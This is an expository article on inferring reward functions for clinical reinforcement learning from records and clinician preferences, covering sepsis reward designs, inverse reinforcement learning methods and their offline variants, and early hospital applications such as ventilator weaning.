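# Learning reward functions from clinicians without live interaction: inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning

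## What is a reward function in medicine, and why learn it from clinicians?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Much of medicine has this form. A doctor starts a drug, sees how the patient responds and adjusts the dose. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019) surveys attempts to learn such sequences in chronic disease, intensive care and several other fields.

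A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each patient state and treatment. A reinforcement learning program looks for the way of treating patients that produces the highest total. In chess, the reward follows from the rules, but medicine has no agreed reward function, so researchers have mostly written their own. The alternative is to infer one from clinicians, either from the treatments they chose (inverse reinforcement learning) or from their judgements that one patient's course went better than another's (preference learning). The standard forms of both methods involve trying out treatments during learning, which is unsafe with patients.

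### A patient with sepsis

The field's usual test problem is sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. To keep mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, doctors traditionally give intravenous fluids until these stop helping, then start vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes this routine and reports hospital mortality above 40% for septic shock, the stage at which fluids alone no longer maintain blood pressure. The right balance between fluids and vasopressors is still disputed.

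Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, show how to turn this into a problem for a program. They took the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis and divided each stay into four-hour steps. The *state* at each step is a list of facts about the patient, drawn from 47 features such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. The *action* is one of 25 treatment options for the next four hours, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the action in each state, or the probability of each action. A *trajectory* is one patient's recorded sequence of states and actions, which has up to 20 steps in this cohort.

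A Markov decision process (MDP) ties these parts together. Yu and colleagues define it by five things: the states, the actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state after each treatment, the reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Nobody knows the true transition function for a septic patient, so researchers who need one estimate it from records, and the estimate is a *transition model*. "Markov" refers to an assumption: the recorded current state contains everything from the past that matters. (It can fail, for instance when the right dose depends on earlier doses that the state leaves out.)

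If a patient's trajectory earns rewards $r_0, r_1, \dots, r_T$, its *return* is

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

and the value of a policy is the average return over the patients it treats. Gottesman and colleagues give a handy example. Let survival earn +100 and death −100 at the last step, let the average stay last 13 steps, and set $\gamma = 0.95$. Since $0.95^{13}$ is about 0.51, a survival 13 steps away is worth 51 points now. In their cohort 21% of patients died, so the value of the physicians' own policy comes to roughly 0.51 × (79 − 21), or 30.

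Choosing a discount factor means judging how heavily to count a patient's later death relative to an earlier one. Suppose the penalty for death is 100 points. At a discount factor of 0.95, a death 20 steps away subtracts 36 points and a death two steps away subtracts 90, so a treatment that merely postpones death appears to do a lot of good. At 0.99, the penalties are 82 and 98. As *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out, a high discount factor makes late deaths count almost as heavily as early ones.

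### Three hand-written rewards

The simplest reward for this patient counts only survival. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual version, which is zero at every step until the last, then +100 if the patient lives and −100 if not. The AI Clinician, a well-known sepsis system from Imperial College London, learned from a reward of this kind, with survival measured at 90 days. Such a reward is hard to object to, but it is very sparse, because the program gets one number after up to 20 dosing decisions and has to infer which of them affected the outcome. Survival also depends on the patient's condition, so a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment.

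Even a reward based on survival requires a decision about when to measure it. Luo and colleagues switched from 90-day to in-hospital mortality because they wanted a closer link between the treatment and the outcome. Such a reward also gives all survivors the same score, whether they go home well or leave hospital newly dependent on dialysis.

A second reward fills in the intermediate steps. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, built it from two measurements: the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24, and blood lactate, which rises when tissues run short of oxygen. At each step before the last, the reward is

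$$r_t = -0.025\cdot\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{SOFA}_{t+1}=\mathrm{SOFA}_t>0]\;-\;0.125\,(\mathrm{SOFA}_{t+1}-\mathrm{SOFA}_t)\;-\;2\tanh(\mathrm{lac}_{t+1}-\mathrm{lac}_t),$$

and the end of the stay brings +15 for survival or −15 for death. The first term is a small charge for organ failure that does not change, the second charges for a worsening SOFA score and pays for an improving one, and the third does the same for lactate. The function tanh flattens out at 1, so no single jump in lactate can move the reward by more than 2.

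In this formula, a lactate rise of 1 mmol/L lowers the reward by about 1.5 points, while a one-point rise in SOFA lowers it by 0.125. The small rise in lactate therefore counts as much as a twelve-point rise in SOFA, which is half the scale. Raghu and colleagues report that they tried several sets of coefficients and wanted the intermediate rewards to stay small beside the final one. That explains the cap, but not why lactate should count for so much more than organ failure. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) still uses the same coefficients and adds a penalty of 10 for breaking sepsis guidelines.

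*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the cardiovascular part of SOFA depends on the vasopressor dose. Starting a vasopressor can therefore raise the score, and lower the reward, even while the patient's circulation improves.

The third reward uses NEWS2, an early-warning score that hospitals compute from vital signs. Luo and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1, subtract it at every step, and subtract another 1 if the patient dies. This gives feedback at every step and leaves no weights to tune. But the penalties add up over time, so an early death can score better than survival. A survivor who stays at 0.3 for eighteen steps (three days) receives −5.4, while a patient who spends four steps at 0.8 and then dies receives −4.2. The reward also doesn't penalize treatment, so a vasopressor that lifts blood pressure into the normal range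 improves the reward regardless of its other effects on the patient.

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) examined how much these rewards miss. They added up their own slightly different version of each reward along real patients' trajectories and compared the totals with other outcomes. The figures below are rank correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

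| Reward | Days free of organ support, first week | Discharge score | Vasopressor burden | Fluid burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 0.38 | 0.41 | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| SOFA and lactate | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| NEWS2 | 0.22 | 0.41 | −0.17 | −0.07 |

None of the three rewards correlates strongly with how heavily doctors treated the patient. This is a little surprising, because sicker patients get more drugs and also do worse, which alone should produce a clear negative correlation. The second and third rewards include more detail, but both track recovery, measured by days free of organ support, less closely than survival alone does.

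### Why the choice matters

Changing the reward function can change which treatment a system recommends. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* by retraining the AI Clinician with one change to its reward. They defined four scenarios that clinical experts considered hazardous, such as leaving a patient with low blood pressure on no vasopressors and little or no fluid, and subtracted 30 points whenever a decision matched one. They found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to change the policy's behaviour. The new policy recommended low-dose vasopressors more often and made 18,929 hazardous recommendations across 984,269 decision points, down from 20,079 under the original policy.

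Tan and colleagues varied only the reward, not the learning algorithm, and they associate outcome-based rewards with more aggressive treatment than the reward they learned from discharge summaries. Luo and colleagues found that the reward also changes which algorithm appears to be best. One method did best most often under the survival reward and another under NEWS2, while under SOFA and lactate every reinforcement learning method did worse than a model that imitated clinicians. I would not read much into the individual rankings, because crude policies such as random dosing sometimes did best too.

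Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, sensibly concludes that if small changes to the reward produce qualitatively different policies, the study has found a problem with how the reward is specified and has not identified the best policy. Somebody has to choose the weights in a composite reward, and those choices are value judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs.

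Language models can also write reward functions. Researchers outside medicine were already using them this way in 2023, and *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to intensive care. It had a language model select the relevant measurements and write the reward as code. The reward gives credit for movement towards normal physiology, gives less credit when measurements are old, and penalises heavy treatment. Policies trained on these rewards scored well, but the scores came from a reward that another language model had generated, so they are little evidence of whether clinicians would agree with it.

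### Learning from records

Reinforcement learning normally works *online*. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a loop in which the program acts on its current policy, observes what happens, updates the policy and repeats. Early policies are bad, and even later ones usually need some exploration, in which the program occasionally picks an action at random to learn its effect. For a patient in septic shock, that would mean a random choice among 25 combinations of drugs. *Offline* learning (also called batch learning) uses a fixed set of records produced by other people's decisions, and tries no new treatment on anyone. Zhao notes that most reinforcement learning in healthcare is offline for this reason, though some low-risk applications, such as phone messages that encourage exercise, do allow experiments.

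However, an offline program cannot test its guesses. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records had hardly any untreated patients for comparison, so nothing in the data contradicted the idea that withholding treatment might work better. This is a failure of *coverage*, the extent to which the records include the states a good policy would encounter and the treatments it would choose. A better reward function cannot fix this, because the records would still lack those patients.

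Most of the sepsis studies use MIMIC, a family of databases of de-identified hospital records. The 2017 and 2018 studies used MIMIC-III. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, covers more than 60,000 intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2008 and 2019. The databases include vital signs, laboratory results, drug doses, fluid intake and output, ventilation and deaths. MIMIC-IV also has a companion set of discharge summaries. Researchers usually reduce the measurements to four-hour averages or totals, which hides what happened within each window.

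The databases capture only part of the reasons for a treatment. Festor and colleagues point out that some patients, such as those with a brain injury, may need a high blood pressure, so a very high vasopressor dose that looks like a mistake in a patient with high pressure may be intentional. Zhao adds that an "action" in the record may be an order and not a dose that reached the patient, and that a missing test can reflect how closely staff were watching. The records also show what clinicians did and what happened next, but they don't include a reward, a number for how good any of it was.

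### What clinicians did and what they judge better

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which clinicians' recorded decisions appear optimal or nearly so. This is attractive because hospitals have already collected large amounts of this data, so clinicians have no extra work to do. In preference learning, a clinician reads two patients' courses and says which went better, and the method looks for a reward function that gives the preferred course the higher return. This doesn't require the treatment in the records to have been good, but someone has to make the comparisons.

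Clinicians' decisions can conflict with experts' stated judgement. In the data of Festor and colleagues, clinicians gave no vasopressors and little or no fluid at 54% of the 29,089 decision points where mean arterial pressure was below 55 mmHg. The study's experts had classed this as hazardous. A reward inferred from the decisions would have to make inaction look reasonable in many of these cases, while a reward built on the experts' judgement would penalise it. It is not obvious which is right. The untreated patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, so the doctors at the bedside may have tolerated a low pressure in someone who was otherwise fairly well, or they may have missed it.

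Discussions of "online" learning often blur the difference between trying new treatments on patients and asking clinicians for judgements. Trying a new treatment on a patient is online learning, and it puts the patient at risk. Showing a clinician two old charts and asking which patient did better takes up the clinician's time but doesn't change anyone's care. Learning from such questions is offline, even if a team asks them every day for a year and chooses each one based on the last answer. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies this arrangement, in which a program may question an expert but may not act in the environment. The difficulty comes when the most useful question is about a course of treatment that no patient has had. The program then needs either a new patient or a transition model that can simulate one. If it uses a simulation, how informative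 the clinician's answer is depends on how realistic the simulation is.

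## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer a reward from treatment records?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain recorded decisions. Control theorists began working on essentially the same problem in the 1960s (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Ng and Russell (2000) gave the classic machine learning formulation in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start from a Markov decision process in which only the reward is unknown, and work out which reward functions would make the observed policy optimal.

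If the reward depends only on the patient's state, the answer is a list of inequalities. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected return of a patient who starts in state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and let $P(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that treatment $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The policy is optimal exactly when

$$\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s') \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a .$$

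Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives this condition in a few lines. It means that the clinician's choice must lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that follow any other treatment. Since $V^\pi$ is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, a standard linear programme can search for rewards that satisfy it.

A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because every treatment is then equally good. Ng and Russell therefore chose the reward that separates the observed policy from its alternatives by the widest amount. The inequalities also require clinicians to be consistent, but clinicians often treat patients with identical recorded states differently. The three classical methods below handle both problems in different ways.

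### Apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$. Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that describe the state, and $w$ is the list of unknown weights. For a patient with sepsis, one feature might be whether blood pressure is low and another whether a vasopressor is running. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals of these features over an average stay:

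$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big].$$

The value of the policy is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. So if a policy's feature expectations are close to the clinicians', its value is close to theirs too, whatever the true weights are (as long as they are bounded). The algorithm uses this as follows:

1. Average the discounted features over the clinicians' trajectories.
2. Pick any starting policy and compute its feature expectations.
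3. Find the weights under which the clinicians beat every policy found so far by the widest margin.
4. Stop if the margin is tiny. Otherwise, find the best policy for these weights, compute its feature expectations and go back to step 3.

In an invented example with $\gamma = 0.9$, a feature present at every step of a very long stay adds up to about 10. Under the clinicians' treatment, low pressure totals 3 and vasopressor use totals 2. The starting policy never gives vasopressors, which doubles the low-pressure total to 6. The first weights are −0.83 for low pressure and +0.55 for vasopressors, so they reward giving the drug whether or not it raises blood pressure. The best policy for those weights gives it constantly, and the next round has to separate the clinicians from that policy as well.

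| Policy | Low pressure | Vasopressor | Value, first weights | Value, second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 3 | 2 | −1.4 | −3.6 |
| Never treat | 6 | 0 | −5.0 | −5.5 |
| Always treat | 1.5 | 10 | +4.3 | −5.5 |

The second weights are −0.91 for low pressure and −0.41 for vasopressors, which is much more sensible because both low pressure and use of the drug are penalized. Finding these weights took one policy that undertreats and one that overtreats.

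Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm may never recover the expert's true reward. Their guarantee covers only performance, and meeting it may require a mixture of policies, with one chosen at random at the start of each trajectory. This is harmless for a simulated car, but in a hospital it could mean choosing at random between undertreating and overtreating a patient because the mixture matches the expert on average.

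Varying lengths of stay cause a more practical problem. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) tried apprenticeship learning on intensive-care records in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, but it did not converge. They blamed features that depended on length of stay and on how often staff inserted or removed the breathing tube, both of which reflect many things besides the quality of clinicians' decisions. They switched to a Bayesian method.

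### Bayesian IRL

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, gives a probability to every candidate reward function instead of picking one. It needs a model of how clinicians choose. Let $Q^*_r(s,a)$ be the expected return, under reward $r$, from giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and treating optimally afterwards. The usual assumption is that better treatments are more likely, according to a Boltzmann distribution:

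$$p(D\mid r) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_r(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_r(s,a')\big)} .$$

$D$ is the set of recorded decisions, $a'$ runs over all the available treatments, and $\beta$ says how reliably clinicians choose the better option. At $\beta$ near 0 they choose at random, and at a very large $\beta$ they always choose the best treatment. (Many papers use the temperature, $\tau = 1/\beta$, instead.) Bayes' theorem then combines this likelihood with a prior $p(r)$, which expresses what seemed plausible beforehand, to give the posterior:

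$$p(r\mid D) \propto p(D\mid r)\,p(r).$$

Yu, Liu and Zhao wanted to infer the weights that clinicians implicitly gave to the seven components of a reward, and they put a uniform prior on those weights. The posterior rarely has a formula, so the original method draws samples from it. At each step, the method changes the reward slightly, solves a reinforcement learning problem to recompute $Q^*_r$, and keeps or rejects the change depending on how well the new reward explains the decisions.

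Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has the benefit of measuring uncertainty in the reward weights. If the records barely constrain the weight on oxygen saturation, for example, the posterior for that weight stays wide, whereas apprenticeship learning would return a single number.

### Maximum entropy IRL

In Bayesian IRL, the clinician's variability sits on top of a perfect plan, since $Q^*_r$ supposes optimal treatment from the next step onwards. Maximum entropy IRL makes variability part of the plan. It models the clinician as maximising reward plus *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. At temperature 1, three equations follow:

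$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V(s')\big]$$

$$V(s) = \ln\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a)$$

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}$$

The first, the *soft Bellman equation*, splits the soft Q-value of a treatment into the immediate reward and the discounted value of what comes next. The second is a smoothed maximum, hence "soft". For two treatments with Q-values of 2 and 0, it gives 2.13, where an ordinary maximum gives 2. The third turns Q-values into treatment probabilities.

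A program fits the model by adjusting the reward until the recorded decisions are as probable as possible. If the reward is linear in features, each adjustment moves the feature weights in the direction of the difference between the clinicians' feature expectations and those of the current policy, so this method also matches feature expectations.

Economists reached the same equations independently. Their *dynamic discrete choice* models assume that people always choose the best option, but that their rewards include a random part the analyst cannot see (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025, *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*). This suits medicine fairly well because doctors know things about their patients that are not recorded in the chart. However, the random part must be drawn independently at each decision. An unrecorded brain injury that calls for a higher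 blood pressure throughout the stay would violate that assumption.

### From a percentage to a reward

Suppose the records contain many identical low-pressure states and clinicians gave a vasopressor in 80% of them. At temperature 1, the ratio of the two probabilities fixes the difference between the Q-values:

$$Q(\text{low},\text{vaso}) - Q(\text{low},\text{none}) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39 .$$

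This number depends on the temperature, which the analyst usually chooses. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) uses a temperature of 0.3, at which the same 80% gives a difference of 0.42.

A Q-value also includes everything that happens later, so 1.39 is not yet a difference in reward. To get one, the analyst has to subtract the part that comes from the future, and this takes a discount factor and a transition model. Let $\gamma = 0.95$, and suppose that blood pressure is back to normal by the next step in 70% of patients given a vasopressor and 40% of the others. If $G$ is the value of a normal-pressure state minus the value of a low-pressure one, then

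$$r(\text{low},\text{vaso}) - r(\text{low},\text{none}) = 1.39 - 0.95\times(0.7-0.4)\times G = 1.39 - 0.285\,G .$$

The same 80% gives a difference of +0.82 with $G = 2$, as if clinicians liked giving the drug for its own sake. With $G = 6$ the difference is −0.32, as if they disliked giving it but did so because it works.

$G$ depends on the unknown rewards. Kang and colleagues therefore use an *anchor action*, a treatment in each state whose reward the analyst knows or is willing to fix. Suppose the anchor is no vasopressor, with a reward of 0 at normal pressure and −3 at low pressure. Suppose also that 10% of patients with normal pressure receive the drug, and that 90% of those left untreated keep a normal pressure. The equations for the untreated patients then give $G \approx 2.85$, and the vasopressor's immediate reward is 0.57 higher than that of no treatment. If the anchor's reward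 at low pressure is −5 instead, $G$ rises to 6.66 and the vasopressor's immediate reward is 0.51 lower than that of no treatment.

Both versions reproduce the clinicians' decisions exactly. Kang and colleagues point out that any anchor works if the goal is only to find a reward that fits the behaviour. But the answer to whether clinicians regard vasopressors as harmful depends on which anchor is chosen.

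### Why the classical methods need a simulator

All three methods have to evaluate policies that no clinician followed. Apprenticeship learning does this in step 4. Directly measuring the feature expectations of the policy that never gives vasopressors would require treating patients that way. Bayesian IRL needs the optimal policy for every reward it considers, including the bad ones. In maximum entropy IRL, the value $V(s')$ includes every treatment available in the next state, even those that clinicians rarely used there.

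*Adversarial IRL* shows this dependence especially clearly. *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* (Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) describes it as a contest between two programs, a policy and a discriminator. The discriminator is trained to distinguish the clinicians' recorded steps from steps produced by the current policy. The reward for a step is $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that the step came from a clinician. The policy learns from this reward and produces new steps, and the cycle repeats until the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart. Every cycle needs new trajectories from the current policy. In robotics a simulator supplies them, but there is no reliable simulator of a patient with sepsis.

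Researchers who have only records use three main substitutes.

### Estimating feature expectations from other people's decisions

Feature expectations obey a recursion of their own. Starting from state $s$ and treatment $a$, and following policy $\pi$ afterwards,

$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\big[\mu^\pi(s',a')\big].$$

This is the equation for Q-values with features in place of the reward, so techniques for estimating Q-values from other people's decisions also work here. Earlier researchers used linear least squares. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) replaced it with a neural network, the *deep successor feature network*, trained to make the two sides of the equation agree on every recorded transition. Successor features are feature expectations that start from a given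 state and action.

The records supply $s$, $a$ and $s'$, but the candidate policy chooses the next action, $a'$. If that policy withholds a vasopressor where clinicians nearly always gave one, the network has little data for estimating what follows, and the recursion spreads any error to the estimates for earlier states. Lee and colleagues warn that the estimates become heavily biased when the candidate policy is far from the clinicians' policy, and that the whole procedure may then fail to converge.

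They address this with a warm start, in which another network learns to predict both the clinician's next action and the patient's next state before IRL begins. This network provides a starting policy close to the clinicians' own, and its inner layers provide the features. They tested the method on three standard control problems, with between 1 and 1,000 recorded episodes, and came close to the expert's performance with about a tenth of the data the older methods needed. The older methods had the same warm start, so the improvement came from the new way of estimating feature expectations.

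A warm start keeps the search close to what the clinicians did, which makes its estimates more reliable but yields fewer informative comparisons. In the vasopressor example, it was the extreme policies that revealed the weights. Features taken from inside a neural network also have no clinical names, so a doctor cannot easily check their weights.

### Simulating patients with a learned transition model

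The second substitute is to build a simulator from the records. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez did this for adversarial IRL with a nearest-neighbour method. To simulate treatment $a$ in state $s$, their program finds the most similar recorded states in which clinicians gave $a$, and uses the state that followed one of them. Every simulated next state therefore comes from a real patient, so the simulator can't produce impossible ones.

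It can still be wrong about what a treatment does. If there are too few similar patients, the program widens the search or uses the closest available treatment, so the simulated patient may get the outcome of a dose the policy did not choose. Small errors also add up over a long stay. Predictions can also be wrong because doctors choose treatments based on how sick patients are. If doctors give high doses mainly to dying patients, high doses will look lethal in a model learned from their records. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez also use a warm start, because no transition model predicts well far from the data.

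*BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) describes Offline ML-IRL, a 2023 method that takes a pessimistic approach. The method learns a transition model and penalises the policy for choosing treatments whose predicted effects are uncertain. It then alternates between finding a good policy under this penalty and adjusting the reward to make the clinicians' decisions more probable.

That protects the policy, but it can distort the reward. Treatments that clinicians avoid are rare in the records, so the model is uncertain about them. The uncertainty penalty may then account for the avoidance by itself, so the learned reward no longer has to include the clinicians' dislike of the treatment. Kang and colleagues also object that the data needed to estimate a transition model grow exponentially with the number of state variables. This is a serious problem with 47 features, although a cruder model needs less data.

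### Penalising violations of the Bellman equation

The third substitute does without a simulator. The program learns a Q-function and a reward function together, and pays a penalty wherever they break the soft Bellman equation on a recorded step. Benac and colleagues use a loss of roughly this form:

$$-\sum_t \ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t) \;+\; \lambda\sum_t \ell\Big(Q(s_t,a_t),\; r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\ln\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s_{t+1},a')\Big).$$

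The first term favors accurate predictions of what clinicians did. In the second, $\ell$ measures the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight that gap gets. The whole formula can be computed from records, so this approach is simple and fast, and several recent methods use a version of it.

The method can turn into plain imitation if the reward may take any value for each state and treatment. A program could then fit the Q-function to the clinicians' percentages and afterwards choose whatever reward makes the Bellman equation hold. The penalty would be zero, and the reward would just restate the percentages in another form. The equation constrains the answer only if something restricts the reward, such as a short list of features. Kang and colleagues use their anchor action for this, and apply the Bellman term only to the recorded steps in which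 clinicians chose that action.

Chance causes another error. Two patients in the same state can respond differently to the same drug, but each recorded step shows only one outcome. If the penalty is a squared difference, its average is

$$(\text{true Bellman error})^2 + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big[V(s')\big],$$

so even a perfect Q-function pays for the patients' natural variability. The program can lower its penalty by pretending that good and bad next states are worth about the same. Kang and colleagues remove this bias with a second function, trained against the first, and need no transition model to do it. They tested the method on simulated decisions about when to replace bus engines, a standard problem in economics.

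The sum over $a'$ is a weak point too, because it includes treatments that nobody gave in similar states, and a Q-function can be wildly optimistic about those. Park adds a conservative penalty that lowers the Q-values of such treatments:

$$\alpha\Big(\ln\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)\Big),$$

where $a$ is the recorded treatment and $\alpha$ sets the strength. By the formula for $\pi$, this equals $-\alpha\ln\pi(a\mid s)$. When the records come only from the clinicians being modelled, then, the pessimism is itself an imitation term. It also treats a treatment that clinicians considered and rejected the same way as one that never came up in a handful of similar cases. Park's tests used simulated robots, where neither ambiguity matters much.

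Two related methods learn Q-values as well as a reward. IQ-Learn fits a Q-function by matching the expert's behaviour, then derives the reward from it. Kang and colleagues point out that this Q-function may not satisfy the Bellman equation, which would make the reward invalid. In *Statistical Methods for Missing Data and Composite Outcomes in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2023) presents a method that learns soft Q-values and the reward jointly, and applies it to MIMIC-III.

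Bayesian methods have also turned to estimating Q-values, because computing a reward from Q-values is much easier than the reverse. A 2021 method by Chan and van der Schaar ties a distribution over rewards to a single estimated Q-function through a soft Bellman penalty. According to Bajgar and colleagues, this makes the posterior far too narrow because it ignores uncertainty about the Q-function. Their method learns a distribution over Q-functions and converts it into one over rewards. It still learns only where it has data, so they recommend adding trajectories from outside the expert's demonstrations. For a hospital, these would have to come from other records, such as those of treatment by less experienced doctors.

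### How IRL differs from imitation

Plain imitation, or *behavioural cloning*, uses only the first part of the loss. It learns the probability that a clinician gives each treatment in each state, but not why the clinician chooses it. In the running example, that probability is 80%. Imitation is an easier problem than IRL because it needs no discount factor, transition model or anchor. Kang and colleagues prove that every solution to their IRL problem also solves the imitation problem, but not the other way round. They recommend imitation for anyone who only wants to predict what clinicians will do.

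Inferring a reward has often made predictions worse than imitation alone. In Lee and colleagues' control experiments, the older IRL methods did worse than the imitation model that supplied their starting policy, while the deep successor feature network matched or beat it.

One reason to infer a reward anyway is that people can inspect it. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez give the example of an intensive-care doctor who says that the goal of a vasopressor is to raise blood pressure, but forgets to mention keeping the dose low. A model that imitates the doctor would reproduce the doses without making that second goal explicit, whereas a learned reward could reveal it for the doctor to confirm or reject.

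The other reason is that a reward can still apply when treatments change. Suppose a better vasopressor restores blood pressure in 90% of low-pressure patients instead of 70%, nothing else changes, and vasopressors don't affect the next state of patients whose pressure is already normal. The imitator still recommends the drug 80% of the time. The reward with the −3 anchor leads to about 85% and the one with the −5 anchor to about 89%, even though both fit the original records equally well.

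## What has inverse reinforcement learning found in hospital data?

Few researchers have applied IRL to real treatment records. Chadi and Mousannif's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare Applications* surveyed work up to 2021 and found only a handful of applications: diabetes prescriptions, the movements of surgeons and patients, mechanical ventilation and sepsis. Several more have followed, mostly using intensive-care records from MIMIC.

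The earliest of these studies, by Asoh and colleagues in 2013, used prescription records from the University of Tokyo Hospital and classed each patient's diabetes as normal, medium or severe. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (2019), Bayesian IRL gave the medium state a reward of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. This result is very odd because, taken literally, it means the doctors preferred their patients to be in the medium state rather than the normal one.

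The likely cause is the assumption that doctors treat almost optimally. Under that assumption, the states where patients spend most of their time must be good, and many of these patients may have stayed at the medium level. Alternatively, the doctors may have deliberately stopped short of normal blood sugar because pushing it too low is dangerous. A model with three states can't distinguish these explanations. Asoh and colleagues called their results preliminary and, according to Chadi and Mousannif, wanted to add longer patient histories and differences between doctors.

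### Seven weights for taking patients off a ventilator

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) studied when to take intensive-care patients off a ventilator and how much propofol, a sedative, to give them in the meantime. Removing the breathing tube too early can mean having to put it back, while waiting too long raises the risk of complications. They used 707 admissions from MIMIC-III, 566 for training and 141 for testing. They left out patients who spent less than 24 hours on the ventilator or died in hospital. The state has 13 features, including heart rate, oxygen saturation, age and ventilator settings. The eight actions combine ventilator on or off with four levels of propofol, and there is one decision every ten minutes.

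The reward had seven fixed components, based on guidelines from the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, and only their weights were unknown. After apprenticeship learning failed to converge, the researchers searched for the weights with Bayesian IRL. For each candidate set, they estimated Q-values from the recorded steps with an ensemble of decision trees, so they needed no simulator. They compared the resulting weights with equal weights and with three random sets.

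| | Learned | Equal | Random 1 | Random 2 | Random 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs in range | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Sharp changes in vital signs (penalty) | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Staying off | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Off despite poor oxygen criteria (penalty) | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
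| Staying on | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Going back on (penalty) | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| **Ventilator decisions matched** | 99.7% | 99.6% | 45.7% | 35.5% | 34.9% |
| **Sedation decisions matched** | 54.2% | 53.9% | 51.0% | 39.1% | 54.1% |
| **Both matched** | 53.9% | 53.5% | 23.5% | 14.1% | 17.2% |

The learned weights look very different from equal weights, but they improve the overall match with clinicians' decisions by only 0.4 percentage points. Equal weights contain no information about what clinicians want, yet they reproduce the decisions about as well, so the match is very weak evidence that clinicians hold the learned priorities.

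The comparison does provide evidence against the random weightings, which did much worse. Most of that difference comes from the ventilator. The published formula adds the "staying on" weight for each step on the ventilator and the "staying off" weight for each step without it. All three random sets give more weight to staying off, which may have led their policies to remove the ventilator far too early. Yu, Liu and Zhao describe the "staying on" component as a penalty for each additional hour of ventilation, and conclude that doctors give it high priority. But the printed formula adds this component instead of subtracting it, so a high weight encourages longer ventilation.

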